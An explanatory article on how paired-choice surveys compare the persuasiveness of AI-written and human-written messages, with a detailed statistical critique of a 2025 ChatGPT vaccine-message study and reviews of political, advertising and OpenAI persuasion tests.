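# Are AI-written persuasive messages more effective than human-written ones? What paired survey experiments show

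## How a paired survey compares AI and human messages

In a paired-choice survey, people see two messages together and choose one, for example the more convincing. Psychologists have measured preferences this way for about a century, and L. L. Thurstone developed the method's statistical basis in 1927. In the past few years, researchers have used it to test whether a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write in response to instructions, writes more persuasive messages than people do. In each pair, a person wrote one message alone, and the LLM either wrote the other or revised a person's draft.

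The question matters largely because AI text costs so little to produce. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) points out that the speed and low cost of LLM writing could expose many more people to persuasive arguments, however good or bad each argument is. In public health, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) lists projects in which models drafted vaccination appeals and messages for people giving up smoking. In advertising, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that generates new ads from a brand's earlier ones and then tests them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections had LLM-based agents text voters, in thousands of conversations a day, sometimes to change the voter's mind. In propaganda, *OpenAI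 says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Iranian operators had ChatGPT improve articles for fake journalists and write batches of political comments, though the comments drew few likes or replies.

Jones and Bergen consider the possibility that LLMs will make little difference to persuasion, because advertisers and campaigners have long refined their craft and a model may not improve on their best messages. Researchers can test this by comparing AI messages with human ones.

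### What the model does when someone asks for a message

Developers train an LLM to predict how people use language by giving it hundreds of billions of words of text, some of it written to persuade. They then train it further, often by rewarding responses that people like. Given an instruction such as "write a 60-word message encouraging parents to vaccinate their child against measles", the model generates a reply one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it.

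A researcher can ask a model to make a human-written message more persuasive or to write a new message from scratch. A revision usually keeps much of the original's argument, so a survey comparing the two mostly measures the effect of the editing. A message written from scratch may differ from the human one in its argument as well as its wording.

The same instruction can produce a different AI text each time, so researchers must decide whether to use the first draft or generate, say, ten and keep the best. Keeping the best adds some human judgement to the AI side of the comparison.

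### From topic to question

Researchers first choose topics. *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) reports a large paired-choice survey of political arguments that did not involve AI. It covered 12 British policy issues that divided politicians and the public but were not the most prominent of the day. A survey on a single topic is cheaper to run, but its result may hold only for that topic.

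Researchers next need a human baseline, which consists of human-written messages and the people who wrote them. They can copy messages from a health agency's website, collect real advertisements or pay people to write. Blumenau and Lauderdale took most of theirs from debates in Parliament and edited them. Researchers then give the model its instructions, ideally the same brief the human writers had, including the topic, side and length.

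A message pair joins one AI message and one human message that argue for the same thing. The reason for keeping both on one side is easiest to see in the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model for paired choices. It gives every message a strength, α, and relates the strengths of an AI message A and a human message H to the probability P that a respondent picks A:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α(A) − α(H)

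Blumenau and Lauderdale use a variant of this model that splits each message's strength into one part for the side of the issue it takes and another for the argument it makes. If both messages take the same side, the first part cancels out, so respondents' support for the policy doesn't favor either message.

Researchers also hide whether a person or an AI wrote each message. In the blind test in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), the texts were labeled only "1" and "2", assigned at random. However, the test asked people to guess which text was human-written before it asked which they preferred, so they were probably thinking about authorship when they chose. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) asked for the guess at the end.

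A message's position on the screen, first or second, can give it an advantage regardless of its content. Researchers can balance this effect by showing the AI message first to half the respondents and the human message first to the other half, which is called counterbalancing. Many instead have a computer randomize the order for each respondent, which produces a nearly even split in a large sample.

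Researchers then ask which message is more persuasive. Some require a choice, while others allow a tie, as Blumenau and Lauderdale did. Their respondents answered "about the same" in 28% of comparisons. Researchers can also ask how strong the preference is. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a scale from −3 to 3, on which 1, 2 and 3 mean that one message is "marginally", "moderately" or "heavily" more persuasive, and the negative numbers mean the same for the other message.

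### A worked example

In an invented example, 200 people each judge one message pair about measles vaccination, and 116 choose the AI message. The win rate, the share of choices that go to the AI message, is 116 / 200, or 58%. A win rate of 50% would mean no preference.

A different 200 people would have given a slightly different figure, so researchers put an interval around it. For a win rate p from n people, the usual approximation is

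p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here the 95% interval is 0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or 0.58 ± 0.068, which is about 51% to 65%. If the researchers repeated the survey many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true win rate in the population they sampled.

The interval lies entirely above 50%, so the result is statistically significant. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 116 to 84 would occur about 3 times in 100, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when that figure is below 5. A significant result is not necessarily a large one, because significance also depends on the number of respondents. If 29 of 50 respondents had chosen the AI message, the win rate would still be 58%, but the interval would run from about 44% to 72% and the result would not be significant. With many thousands of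 respondents, a win rate of 51% would be significant.

The number of pairs each person judges can affect the confidence interval, and the treatment of ties can affect the win rate. Fifty people who judge four pairs each supply 200 choices, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the correct interval is usually wider than the formula for 200 independent choices gives. In a survey where 90 people choose the AI message, 70 choose the human one and 40 answer "about the same", the AI message's win rate is 45% if ties stay in the total, 56% if they are excluded and 55% if each counts as half a win. Researchers who report a win rate need to say how they counted ties.

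The mean strength score can favor the message that fewer people chose if their preferences are stronger. If the 116 people who chose the AI message all found it marginally more persuasive (+1 each) and the 84 others found the human message moderately more persuasive (−2 each), the mean is (116 − 168) / 200, or −0.26, which favors the human message.

The 58% result supports the claim that, among people like these respondents, more prefer this AI message than this human message when they see both and answer this question. It does not show that LLMs write better than people in general, because that would require many pairs, and this comparison used only one draft from one model and one text from one human source.

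A single pair of messages also can't show why the AI message won. Researchers usually want to measure the source effect, which is the difference in outcome due to whether an AI or a person wrote the message, with all else equal. But two messages rarely differ only in who wrote them. If the AI message is also longer, researchers can't tell from people's choices whether length or authorship made it more persuasive. This problem is called confounding. Using many messages helps, because features such as length then vary within each source and researchers can adjust for them. Partly for this reason, Blumenau and Lauderdale tested 24 separate arguments for each style of rhetoric they studied.

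The 58% figure measures how persuasive respondents say a message is. Blumenau and Lauderdale distinguish this judged persuasiveness from persuasion, which is a change in the respondent's own position. A respondent can rate a message as persuasive without changing their mind.

### Rating one message at a time

Researchers can also ask people to rate each message by itself instead of showing them a pair. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023), participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with statements such as "This message makes vaping seem less appealing to me". The researchers then compare the average ratings of the AI and human messages. Like choices between paired messages, these ratings measure how persuasive people judge the messages to be.

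Rating scales are a weak point in these comparisons because people use numbers differently. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) gives the example of two annotators who score the same word 7 and 8 out of 9, and notes that some people favour the middle of any scale. In a survey, a generous rater might give the AI message 6 and the human message 5, while a strict rater might give them 4 and 3. Both prefer the AI message by a point, but if the generous rater sees only the human message and the strict rater sees only the AI message, the human message scores higher, 5 to 4. In a large sample, these differences between raters mostly average out, but the remaining noise can hide a small difference between the messages. Having every person rate both messages removes much of the problem.

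### Assigning people to a message and measuring their opinion

In the third design, respondents give their own opinion on the issue and aren't asked to judge the message. A computer first assigns each person at random to read the AI message, the human message or nothing relevant. The people who read nothing relevant are the control group, and their answers show what opinion is without the persuasion. In the persuasion experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), the control group read off-topic text about subjects such as coral reefs and lighthouses. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is evidence that the message caused it.

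The outcome here is attitude change, the shift in a person's own opinion that a message causes. Researchers measure it against a control group or against the person's earlier answer. In another invented example, average support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100 is 50 in the control group, 54 after the human message and 55 after the AI message. The human message moved opinion by 4 points and the AI message by 5, so the AI message leads by 1 point.

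A small difference in persuasiveness between an AI message and a human one is very hard to detect because people's opinions on a policy vary widely. If those opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, 200 people in each group give a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points on the difference between the messages. Cutting the margin to 1 point would take nearly 7,000 people in each group.

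Asking people for their views both before and after they read a message reduces noise, because researchers can account for where each person started. However, McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, tested the same arguments both ways and found that asking twice tended to produce larger shifts than asking once after random assignment. Their explanation is that people may take the second question as an invitation to revise their answer. Researchers can guard against this by also questioning a control group twice.

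### Why researchers like pairs

A paired survey needs fewer readers than designs that require thousands. Each respondent picks the better of two messages, so differences in how strictly people use a rating scale don't affect the result. That makes small differences in quality easier to see. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) adds that the task is simple enough for people without training.

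Paired comparison can also be quick. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces of work and 4.73 minutes to score work against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria. Their comparisons also recovered a known order of quality better than their scores did. But scoring against a rubric takes much more work than giving a single rating, so comparison probably saves less time in a persuasion survey. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports no significant time saving for the simple task of judging image captions, although people agreed with each other more when they compared captions than when they rated them.

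Paired surveys become less efficient if researchers want to compare every message with every other, because 30 messages make 435 possible pairs. Most AI-versus-human surveys avoid this by matching each AI message with one human message.

Another reason Blumenau and Lauderdale give for using pairs is that voters encounter competing arguments in real life. This reason applies less well when both messages argue for the same thing. A parent deciding about a vaccine seldom sees two versions of one appeal side by side, but a health officer or campaign manager choosing which version to send does.

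## The 2025 vaccine-message survey, step by step

Small public health departments often have no communications staff, so Gullison and Fu (2025) of Dartmouth College, in *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, had ChatGPT revise existing vaccination messages. They then asked people whether the revision or the original was more convincing. In their abstract, they report that people rated the ChatGPT versions slightly higher, and that longer ChatGPT versions generally scored higher. They also report that respondents had no major concerns about ChatGPT, and that a message's score depended on whether it came first or second. However, their figures establish neither the higher rating nor the effect of length, and the order of the messages may account for the ChatGPT versions' small lead.

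### The messages and the prompt

The researchers collected six vaccination messages from the web, mostly tweets, and presumed that people had written them all. The sources included the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the World Health Organization, the National Health Service, a local health department and an individual Twitter user. The researchers included a seventh message in the survey, the transcript of a video ad for a pneumococcal vaccine, only as a pilot and left it out of the analysis.

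According to the review *Vaccine communication*, Karinshak and colleagues found that people rated pro-vaccination messages by GPT-3, an earlier model, as more effective than the CDC's own, though people had picked those messages out of the model's output. When Gullison and Fu asked ChatGPT to write vaccination messages from scratch, they found the results formulaic and unoriginal, so they turned to revision instead.

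The researchers tried several prompts and kept the one that changed the originals most, which was "Make this message more interesting" followed by the message. ChatGPT's versions were often much longer than the originals, so the researchers limited each one to five words more than its original. The paper's regression results imply that the ChatGPT versions averaged about 37 words. If ChatGPT used all five extra words each time, the originals averaged about 32 words and the revisions were about 16% longer.

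The revisions were generally more enthusiastic, with more exclamation points and urgent phrases that the originals lacked, such as "Don't wait!" and "Get vaccinated today!" The survey's test of revisions therefore mostly measures whether people like this style of editing. The style may come largely from the prompt, which asked for a more interesting message rather than a more persuasive one. Gullison and Fu chose the prompt by their own judgement, and they suggest that future studies try other models and prompts and let respondents rank the results. They say only that their version of ChatGPT was based on the GPT-3 architecture, so their results concern a much weaker model than those available in late 2026.

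### The respondents

The researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them 10 cents each. The invitation described a study of vaccination messaging and didn't mention ChatGPT. Respondents gave their age, race, gender and education, compared the message pairs, answered a comprehension question that required one specific response, and finished with two questions about ChatGPT. The six pairs alone come to about 400 words, so anyone who read them carefully earned only a few dollars an hour.

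Gullison and Fu removed people who failed the comprehension question or shared an internet address with another respondent, and anyone the survey software flagged as a likely duplicate or bot. This cut the sample by nearly a third. They report that 138 people remained in their results section, but 136 in their methods section.

The reported means show that the analysis used both sample sizes, 138 people and 136. Every score is a whole number, so any mean must equal a whole number divided by the number of scores. The overall mean, printed as 0.1074879, equals 89/828, and 828 is six scores from each of 138 people. The two means for message order, 0.788603 and −1.209558, equal 429/544 and −329/272, which fit 136 people judging four pairs and two pairs respectively. The discrepancy makes little difference to the results, since with 136 people the overall mean would be 0.12 instead of 0.11.

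### A choice, then its strength

For each pair, labeled A and B, respondents picked the more convincing message and then rated from 1 to 5 how much more convincing it was. The researchers counted the rating as positive if the respondent had picked the ChatGPT version and negative if they had picked the original, so a rating of 2 for the original scored −2.

The scale therefore runs from −5 to 5 with no zero. The first question didn't allow a tie and the lowest strength was 1, so respondents who saw no difference still had to favor one message by at least one point. The missing zero also means that moving from −1 to 1 changes the score by two points, while every other step changes it by one.

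A neutral option matters more when two messages are alike, and here one was a light revision of the other. The option wouldn't have identified everyone who lacked a real preference. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) note in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that when people compare two identical samples and may answer "no preference", a sizable proportion still report a preference. But without the option, everyone who is indifferent must guess or fall back on a habit such as picking the first message.

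In *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009) tested several versions of this two-step format in US national surveys on subjects such as presidential approval and military spending. They judged each version by how well its answers predicted people's related opinions. The best version began with three options, one of them neutral, and then offered three levels of strength to people who had picked a side. Gullison and Fu used two options and five levels. Malhotra and colleagues did not test five levels or ask people to compare messages, so their findings are only indirect evidence that a different scale would have worked better here.

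### The overall result

The ChatGPT version scored higher on average in four of the six pairs, and the original scored higher in the other two. Across all six, the mean was 0.107 in favor of ChatGPT, a very small lead on a scale that runs to 5. If every respondent had given a strength of 4 every time, that mean would correspond to a ChatGPT win rate of about 51.3%. Gullison and Fu don't report the actual win rates.

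The researchers tested whether the mean differed from zero and got a p-value of 0.46. If there were no real preference, chance alone would produce a mean at least this far from zero about 46% of the time. The test result implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.40, which is compatible with a slight preference for the originals, no preference, or a modest preference for the ChatGPT versions. This interval applies only to these six pairs, and one for vaccine messages in general would be much wider.

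The survey also had too few participants to reliably detect a small advantage. It would have had an 80% chance of producing a significant result only if the true advantage were about 0.4 points, nearly four times the observed lead.

Gullison and Fu report in their results that the mean is not significant, but they leave this out of their abstract. In their discussion, they write that four of the ChatGPT versions scored "significantly higher" than the originals, although they report no test of any single pair. If most people gave strengths of around 4, the margin of error on one pair's mean would be roughly 0.7 points, so a mean of 1 would be significant but a mean of 0.5 would not. Some of the four may well have passed such a test, but the averages in the text aren't enough to tell which.

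### Differences between the pairs

The overall mean was close to zero, but the six pairs had very different scores. The researchers compared them with an analysis of variance, which checks whether several averages differ by more than the variation among individual answers would produce. The p-value was 6.68 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one in a billion, so chance variation between respondents does not plausibly explain the differences.

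This test can't identify the cause. ChatGPT may have improved some messages and weakened others. That would fit the results of *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, in which people found GPT-4's messages about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine more persuasive than human-written ones on themes such as conformity, but less persuasive on the convenience of getting vaccinated. But the pairs in Gullison and Fu's survey also differed in which version came first, which could have produced the same pattern.

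The researchers write that respondents' mean scores had two peaks, at −4 and 4, and infer that people rated the ChatGPT versions either very highly or very poorly. This can't be true of the means, because the t-test on the overall result implies that they had a standard deviation of about 1.7. With that spread, at most 25 of the 138 respondents could have averaged 4 or above, or −4 or below. The peaks almost certainly come from individual scores.

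Two peaks in single scores would be weak evidence that people were divided over ChatGPT's writing. Suppose someone prefers the ChatGPT version in three pairs and the original in the other three, each time with a strength of 4. This person adds three scores to each peak, but their mean score is zero. If 4 is a common answer to "how much more convincing?", scores will peak at −4 and 4 whatever people think of ChatGPT.

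The two-step format may itself encourage strong answers. *The Likert Scale Revisited* (Albaum, 1997) compared one-step and two-step versions of agreement scales among university students in three countries. The two-step version generally drew more extreme answers. It also predicted the students' product preferences better, so the extreme answers were not just noise.

### Message length

To study length, Gullison and Fu plotted the word count of each ChatGPT version against its average score and fitted a straight line:

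score = −0.177 + 0.008 × number of words

The researchers call 0.008 a correlation coefficient, but it is the slope of the line. It means a ChatGPT version with ten more words scored about 0.08 points higher. The p-value for the slope is 0.77. They then repeated the analysis with only the four ChatGPT versions that came first in their pairs, so that differences in order couldn't affect the result. The slope rose to 0.011 and the p-value fell to 0.53.

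Neither result is close to significant, and significance would have been hard to reach with so few data points. The figure captions give a sample size of 138, but each line is fitted to only six or four points, one per message. More respondents would make each point more precise but wouldn't add points. With six points, the p-value implies a 95% interval for the slope of roughly −0.06 to 0.08 points per word. A message with 20 more words might score anywhere from 1.2 points lower to 1.6 points higher, so the data can't rule out a large effect in either direction.

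Gullison and Fu concede in their results that the analysis lacks statistical power, but they write in the abstract that ChatGPT messages "generally scored higher when they were longer", and they recommend ChatGPT particularly for longer messages. They reason that a longer message gives ChatGPT more to edit, which may be true, but their survey provides no real evidence for it.

The analysis also doesn't test whether people prefer the longer message in a pair. Because of the word limit, a long ChatGPT version always came from a long original. The fitted line therefore compares pairs of long messages with pairs of short ones, and a positive slope would mean that ChatGPT's editing helped long messages more.

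The limit removed most of the difference in length within each pair, provided that ChatGPT kept to it. This strengthens the design by making it easier to separate the effect of a message's source from the effect of its length. Some difference remains in the shortest messages, since five extra words lengthen a 15-word tweet by a third but a 50-word tweet by only a tenth.

### Which message came first

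The largest pattern in the survey involves message order. The ChatGPT version came first in four pairs, and the original came first in two. The table shows the scores for each group, with totals calculated from the published means.

| Order | Pairs | Scores | Total points for ChatGPT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT version first | 4 | 544 | +429 | +0.79 |
| Original first | 2 | 272 | −329 | −1.21 |
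| All pairs | 6 | 816 | +100 | +0.12 |

In both groups, the message that came first did better on average. Its lead across all six pairs was 0.93 points, more than seven times ChatGPT's lead in the same data. Gullison and Fu suggest that being first may give a message a psychological advantage, or that some people may have clicked the first option without responding properly.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether a message's position affected responses, because each pair always appeared in the same order. The paper is inconsistent about this order. Gullison and Fu write that they randomized the order of A and B, but they also describe four questions with the ChatGPT version first and two with it second, and they suggest that future surveys randomize the order "each time".

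Judging from the number of scores, all respondents must have seen a given pair in the same order. The ChatGPT version came first in 544 of the 816 scores, which is exactly four pairs for each of 136 people. If a computer had randomized the order for each respondent, that version would have come first in about half of the scores, or 408. The researchers may have drawn the order at random once for each pair and then kept it, which would explain both of their descriptions.

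Each pair appeared in only one order, so the effect of position can't be separated from the effect of the message. People may have favored whichever message they saw first. Or ChatGPT may have improved four messages and made two worse, and the two it made worse happened to be the ones where the original came first. Both could be partly true. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test the same pair in both orders.

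Gullison and Fu report a p-value of 0.006 for the difference between the two groups. A two-point gap across 816 separate scores would give a far smaller p-value, so they probably compared the six pair averages, four against two. With so few averages, the result depends heavily on the test's assumption that they follow a bell-shaped distribution. An exact test avoids that assumption. There are 15 ways to choose which two of the six pairs have the original first. Even if those two pairs had the lowest scores, this would happen by chance 1 time in 15, for a p-value of 0.067. The exact test therefore could not reach the conventional threshold of 0.05 with six pairs split this way.

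If there was a position effect, it favored ChatGPT overall, because the ChatGPT version came first twice as often as the original. A respondent who always picked the first message with a strength of 4, without reading either, would give the ChatGPT versions 16 points and the originals 8, a net 8 points for ChatGPT. Eleven such respondents would add 88 points. The overall mean of 0.107 comes from a total of 89 points among 138 people, so those eleven could account for nearly all of it.

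A simple check is to give the two orders equal weight, as if the ChatGPT version had come first in half of the pairs:

(0.79 − 1.21) / 2 = −0.21

The result reverses, and the originals now lead. Equal weighting cancels the advantage of coming first if that advantage is the same number of points in every pair.

The −0.21 figure shows how fragile the original result is. Whether ChatGPT comes out slightly ahead or slightly behind depends on how many pairs happened to show its version first. The figure is not a corrected estimate of how good ChatGPT's revisions were, because two pairs account for half of its weight and it assumes that ChatGPT's revisions were equally good in both groups. If those two revisions were poor, the calculation counts them too heavily. Reanalysis can't recover what the result would have been with a balanced design.

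### What respondents thought of ChatGPT

At the end of the survey, Gullison and Fu told respondents that ChatGPT had augmented half of the messages. They then asked how knowing this about a message would influence their opinion of it, on a scale from −3 to 3. The mean was 1.56, significantly above zero (p < 10⁻¹⁵). Of the 138 respondents, 122 gave a positive score, 8 a negative score and 8 a zero.

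Respondents could also leave a comment, and the word they used most was "good". A minority objected. Some feared that ChatGPT would replace workers, one raised a concern about intellectual property, and some found the messages "a bit over the top".

The researchers also checked whether people with a more favorable view of ChatGPT gave its versions higher scores. The correlation was 0.06 (p = 0.46), so views of ChatGPT explained about 0.4% of the variation in respondents' mean scores. The 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.23, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely. The researchers also found no significant relationship between the scores and age, race, gender or education.

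Respondents rated the messages before they learned of ChatGPT's role, so the correlation only shows whether people who like ChatGPT also tend to like its style when they don't know the source. It can't show how a label such as "written with ChatGPT" would affect the ratings. Gullison and Fu acknowledge that their results might differ if respondents knew in advance which messages ChatGPT had revised.

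They nonetheless conclude that health agencies don't need to worry much about how the public would react to ChatGPT. The evidence for this is thin. The respondents were people who do paid tasks online, who may be more comfortable with AI than the general public, and they were predicting their own reactions to a label they had not seen. The survey didn't test whether people trust a vaccine message less when it carries that label, which is what a health department would want to know.

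### Funding and publication

Merck, which makes vaccines, partly funded the study through its program for research proposed by outside investigators. The company has a large financial interest in vaccination. Merck (2026) reported $5.2 billion in 2025 sales of its HPV vaccine, Gardasil. In the program's *2024 Area of Interest for Vaccination Confidence* (2024), Merck invited proposals on generative AI as a source of vaccine disinformation or a solution to it, but Gullison and Fu don't say which call their grant came from.

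Merck gains if more people get vaccinated, but it has no obvious stake in whether ChatGPT or a health agency writes the better tweet. Its funding may help explain the choice of topic, but is less likely to explain the gap between the abstract and the results, since the paper includes the p-values that undercut its claims.

The bibliographic database dblp lists Gullison and Fu's paper only as an April 2025 preprint. It lists no later journal or conference version that revises the figures or resolves the contradiction about order.

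## Other side-by-side tests in politics, advertising and AI company evaluations

Gullison and Fu couldn't establish whether people preferred ChatGPT's revisions to the original vaccine messages. Other researchers have run side-by-side tests on political arguments, phone ads, fact-checks and debates, mostly with texts that the AI wrote from scratch. The AI tied or won in most of them. But several of these tests used only a handful of texts or inexperienced human writers, and the size of the AI's lead seems to depend heavily on which human texts were used for comparison.

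### Political arguments from an early open model

Palmer and Spirling, political scientists at New York University and Princeton, published one of the earlier tests in 2023. They had paid online workers and an open model made by Meta write arguments for and against positions in US politics. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then picked the more convincing of two arguments, one written by a person and one by the model.

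When the judges didn't know who wrote each argument, their choices split about evenly between the AI and human arguments, according to the review by Noels and colleagues. Palmer and Spirling also told a randomly chosen group of judges which argument came from an AI, and this group leaned toward the human arguments, a shift Noels and colleagues describe as slight. The label probably caused the shift, because judges were assigned at random to see it. However, more people in the informed group failed to complete the task adequately and dropped out of the analysis, so the two groups may no longer have been quite alike.

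The main weakness is that Palmer and Spirling curated the responses before any judge saw them. For four of their prompts, they generated 300 arguments each to learn how many usable ones to expect. The tie therefore shows what the model could produce with an editor's help, and its unedited output might have done worse. They present their findings as "possibility" results, which seems right. The human competition was also modest, since the writers were crowd workers and not speechwriters or campaign staff.

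Noels and colleagues also report that the AI arguments were generally easier to read and more positive in tone. Even so, judges who didn't know who wrote each argument had no overall preference.

### One-line phone ads

*LLM-Generated Ads*, a December 2025 paper by Elyas Meguellati and colleagues, reports two advertising studies. In Study 1, 400 American Mechanical Turk workers saw four one-line ads for an invented phone, all with the same picture, and picked the one they preferred. Two ads targeted people high in openness, who tend to welcome new ideas, and two targeted people high in neuroticism, who tend to worry. For each trait, GPT-3.5 wrote one ad, and the other was a human-written ad from an earlier academic experiment on personality-targeted advertising by Winter and colleagues.

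GPT-3.5's two ads took 51.1% of the choices. With 400 choices, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 56%, so the data fit a modest lead for either side as well as a tie. (The published shares can't come from exactly 400 choices, because each would then be a multiple of 0.25%, but a small discrepancy would barely change the interval.)

The average combines opposite results for the two traits. The human ad for openness was the most popular of the four, with 31.8% of choices against 26.2% for GPT-3.5's. For neuroticism, GPT-3.5's ad got 24.9% and the human ad got 17.0%. If the other ads on the screen didn't affect how people compared each pair, the AI's win rate was 45% for openness and 59% for neuroticism. With a better human ad for neuroticism, the human ads could have won overall.

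Each person rated one of the four ads by itself before choosing. Equal numbers of people had seen each ad, so familiarity favored neither source overall. The ratings also showed no significant difference between AI and human ads among people whose personality matched the ad. People high in openness rated the product 4.14 out of 5 after seeing GPT-3.5's openness ad and 4.13 after seeing the human one.

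Meguellati and colleagues conclude that the model performed on a par with human experts. Their baseline is weaker than "human experts" suggests, because an ad written for a personality experiment has to express one trait clearly, which is a different task from selling phones.

### Complete ads with pictures

In Study 2, which used newer models, participants clearly preferred the AI ads. Meguellati and colleagues recruited 800 Americans through Prolific, another website for paid research, and randomly assigned 200 people to each of four persuasion principles. The authority ads relied on expert endorsement, the consensus ads on the phone's popularity, the cognition ads on a logical case for its features, and the scarcity ads on limited availability. Each person saw one AI ad and one human ad in random order and picked a favorite.

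Participants picked the AI ad in 473 of the 800 choices, or 59.1%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 63%. The share was 63.0% for authority, 62.5% for consensus, 59.5% for cognition and 51.5% for scarcity.

The researchers describe an advantage of 18.2 percentage points and a medium effect. Both compare the AI's share of choices with the human share, and the two shares add up to 100%. Measured from an even split, the AI's advantage is 9.1 points and the effect size, Cohen's h, falls from 0.37 to 0.18, which is small by the usual convention.

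A more serious limit is that there were only four pairs of ads. The interval of 56% to 63% allows for chance in who took part, but not in which ads the researchers happened to use. A rough way to include both is to treat the four win rates as a small sample from all the pairs they might have made, which widens the interval for the average pair to about 51% to 68%. The AI still comes out ahead, though the lower end is barely above 50%.

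The small number of pairs also weakens the comparison between principles. A test of whether the four win rates differ gives a p-value of about 0.07, short of the conventional threshold for significance. Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because each principle had only one pair. Meguellati and colleagues may be right that urgent offers put people on guard whoever makes the ad, which would explain why the AI gained nothing from scarcity, but one poor AI scarcity ad would have produced the same result.

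The ads also differed in their pictures. Midjourney, an image generator, made the AI pictures, and 32% of the written comments mentioned things like better colors or a closer fit between picture and words in the AI ads. One person who preferred a human ad said the other had too much brown. The 59.1% therefore reflects preferences between whole ads, and an unknown part of it is due to the image generator. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the writing by combining each text with each picture.

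GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 produced the candidate AI ads, and one of the researchers, a computer scientist with no training in advertising, chose the version to use. The team argues that the result is therefore a lower bound, because a professional would have chosen better. However, even an amateur's favorite is likely to beat a typical draft, and the researchers don't describe any similar selection among the human ads. They also don't say who made the human ads for this study. If those people had no more training than the researcher who picked the AI ads, the study shows that AI ads beat ads made by amateurs.

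Respondents also chose the ad they preferred, but were not asked which was more persuasive. Someone can like an ad's picture without becoming more interested in the phone.

### Did people mark the AI ads down?

After choosing, the 800 respondents in Study 2 guessed which ad an AI had made. About 58% guessed correctly, and respondents' guesses were related to their choices.

| | Guessed correctly | Guessed wrongly |
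|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI ad | 235 | 238 |
| Chose the human ad | 232 | 95 |
| AI win rate | 50.3% | 71.5% |

Meguellati and colleagues call the gap of 21.2 points a "detection penalty", which they interpret as people becoming less willing to choose the AI ad once they recognized it. Among those who guessed correctly, the AI and human ads effectively tied, with 235 choices (50.3%) to 232 (49.7%). The researchers say the AI ads still won, but they compare the 50.3% with 40.9%, which is the human ads' share among all 800 people.

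The order of the questions casts doubt on the penalty. People chose an ad first and guessed who made it afterwards, so liking an ad may have led them to believe that a person made it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that when the source is hidden, liking a work and believing that a person made it go together. They analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and named a favorite. Among both respondents hostile to AI art and those keen on it, between a third and two fifths chose as their favorite an AI picture that they believed was human-made. They also found the same pattern in an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before judging who wrote them. They note that liking a work could affect beliefs about who made it, that those beliefs could affect liking, or both.

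The table could arise without any bias against AI ads. If respondents didn't care who made an ad and could spot the AI one about 60% of the time, but were more inclined to think a person made the ad they preferred, they would be more accurate when they preferred the human ad and less accurate when they preferred the AI ad. A shift of 11 points in each direction would make accuracy 71% and 49%, close to the actual 71.0% and 49.7%.

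The researchers also report that 29.4% of participants (235 people) chose the AI ad despite knowing its origin, but some of them guessed correctly by luck, since a random guess between two ads is right half the time. For the scarcity pair, only 31% guessed correctly, so most people mistook the human ad for the AI's. The claim that younger people are much better at spotting AI also needs caution, because the correct guesses in the age breakdown add up to 484, while the total elsewhere in the paper is 467.

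Researchers can properly measure a penalty for AI authorship by telling a random group who wrote each message before they choose, as Palmer and Spirling did. That way, people can't base their guesses about the source on which message they prefer.

### OpenAI's persuasion tests

AI companies have run persuasion tests before releasing models. OpenAI (2024) described several in the system card for o1, a report on the model's safety testing. People judged the texts in two of these tests. In one, they compared texts side by side, but only texts from OpenAI's models. In the other, they rated human and AI texts one at a time, so neither test measured how often AI messages beat human ones.

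In OpenAI's side-by-side test, people saw two short political messages from different models and picked the more persuasive one, as if reading them on social media. Both messages argued for the same side and came from the same prompt. The prompts called for a range of approaches, including sarcasm, disparagement and logical reasoning. A version of o1 without its safety restrictions won 47.1% of comparisons against GPT-4o. OpenAI left out the released version because it refused to write the messages.

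In its overview, OpenAI says this test measures persuasiveness relative to humans as well as other models, but the reported results compare only models. Even if o1 roughly matches GPT-4o, readers can't tell how either compares with a person. The text of the card also doesn't give the number of choices, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval around the 47.1%.

The test with human writing used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Evaluators read a post with one reply, human or AI, and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 evaluations.

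OpenAI used these ratings to calculate the chance that a randomly selected AI reply scored higher than a randomly selected human one. It was about 80% to 90% for o1, GPT-4o and two related models. Unlike a win rate, the figure doesn't come from evaluators comparing the two replies. It combines the scores of people who may have used the scale differently.

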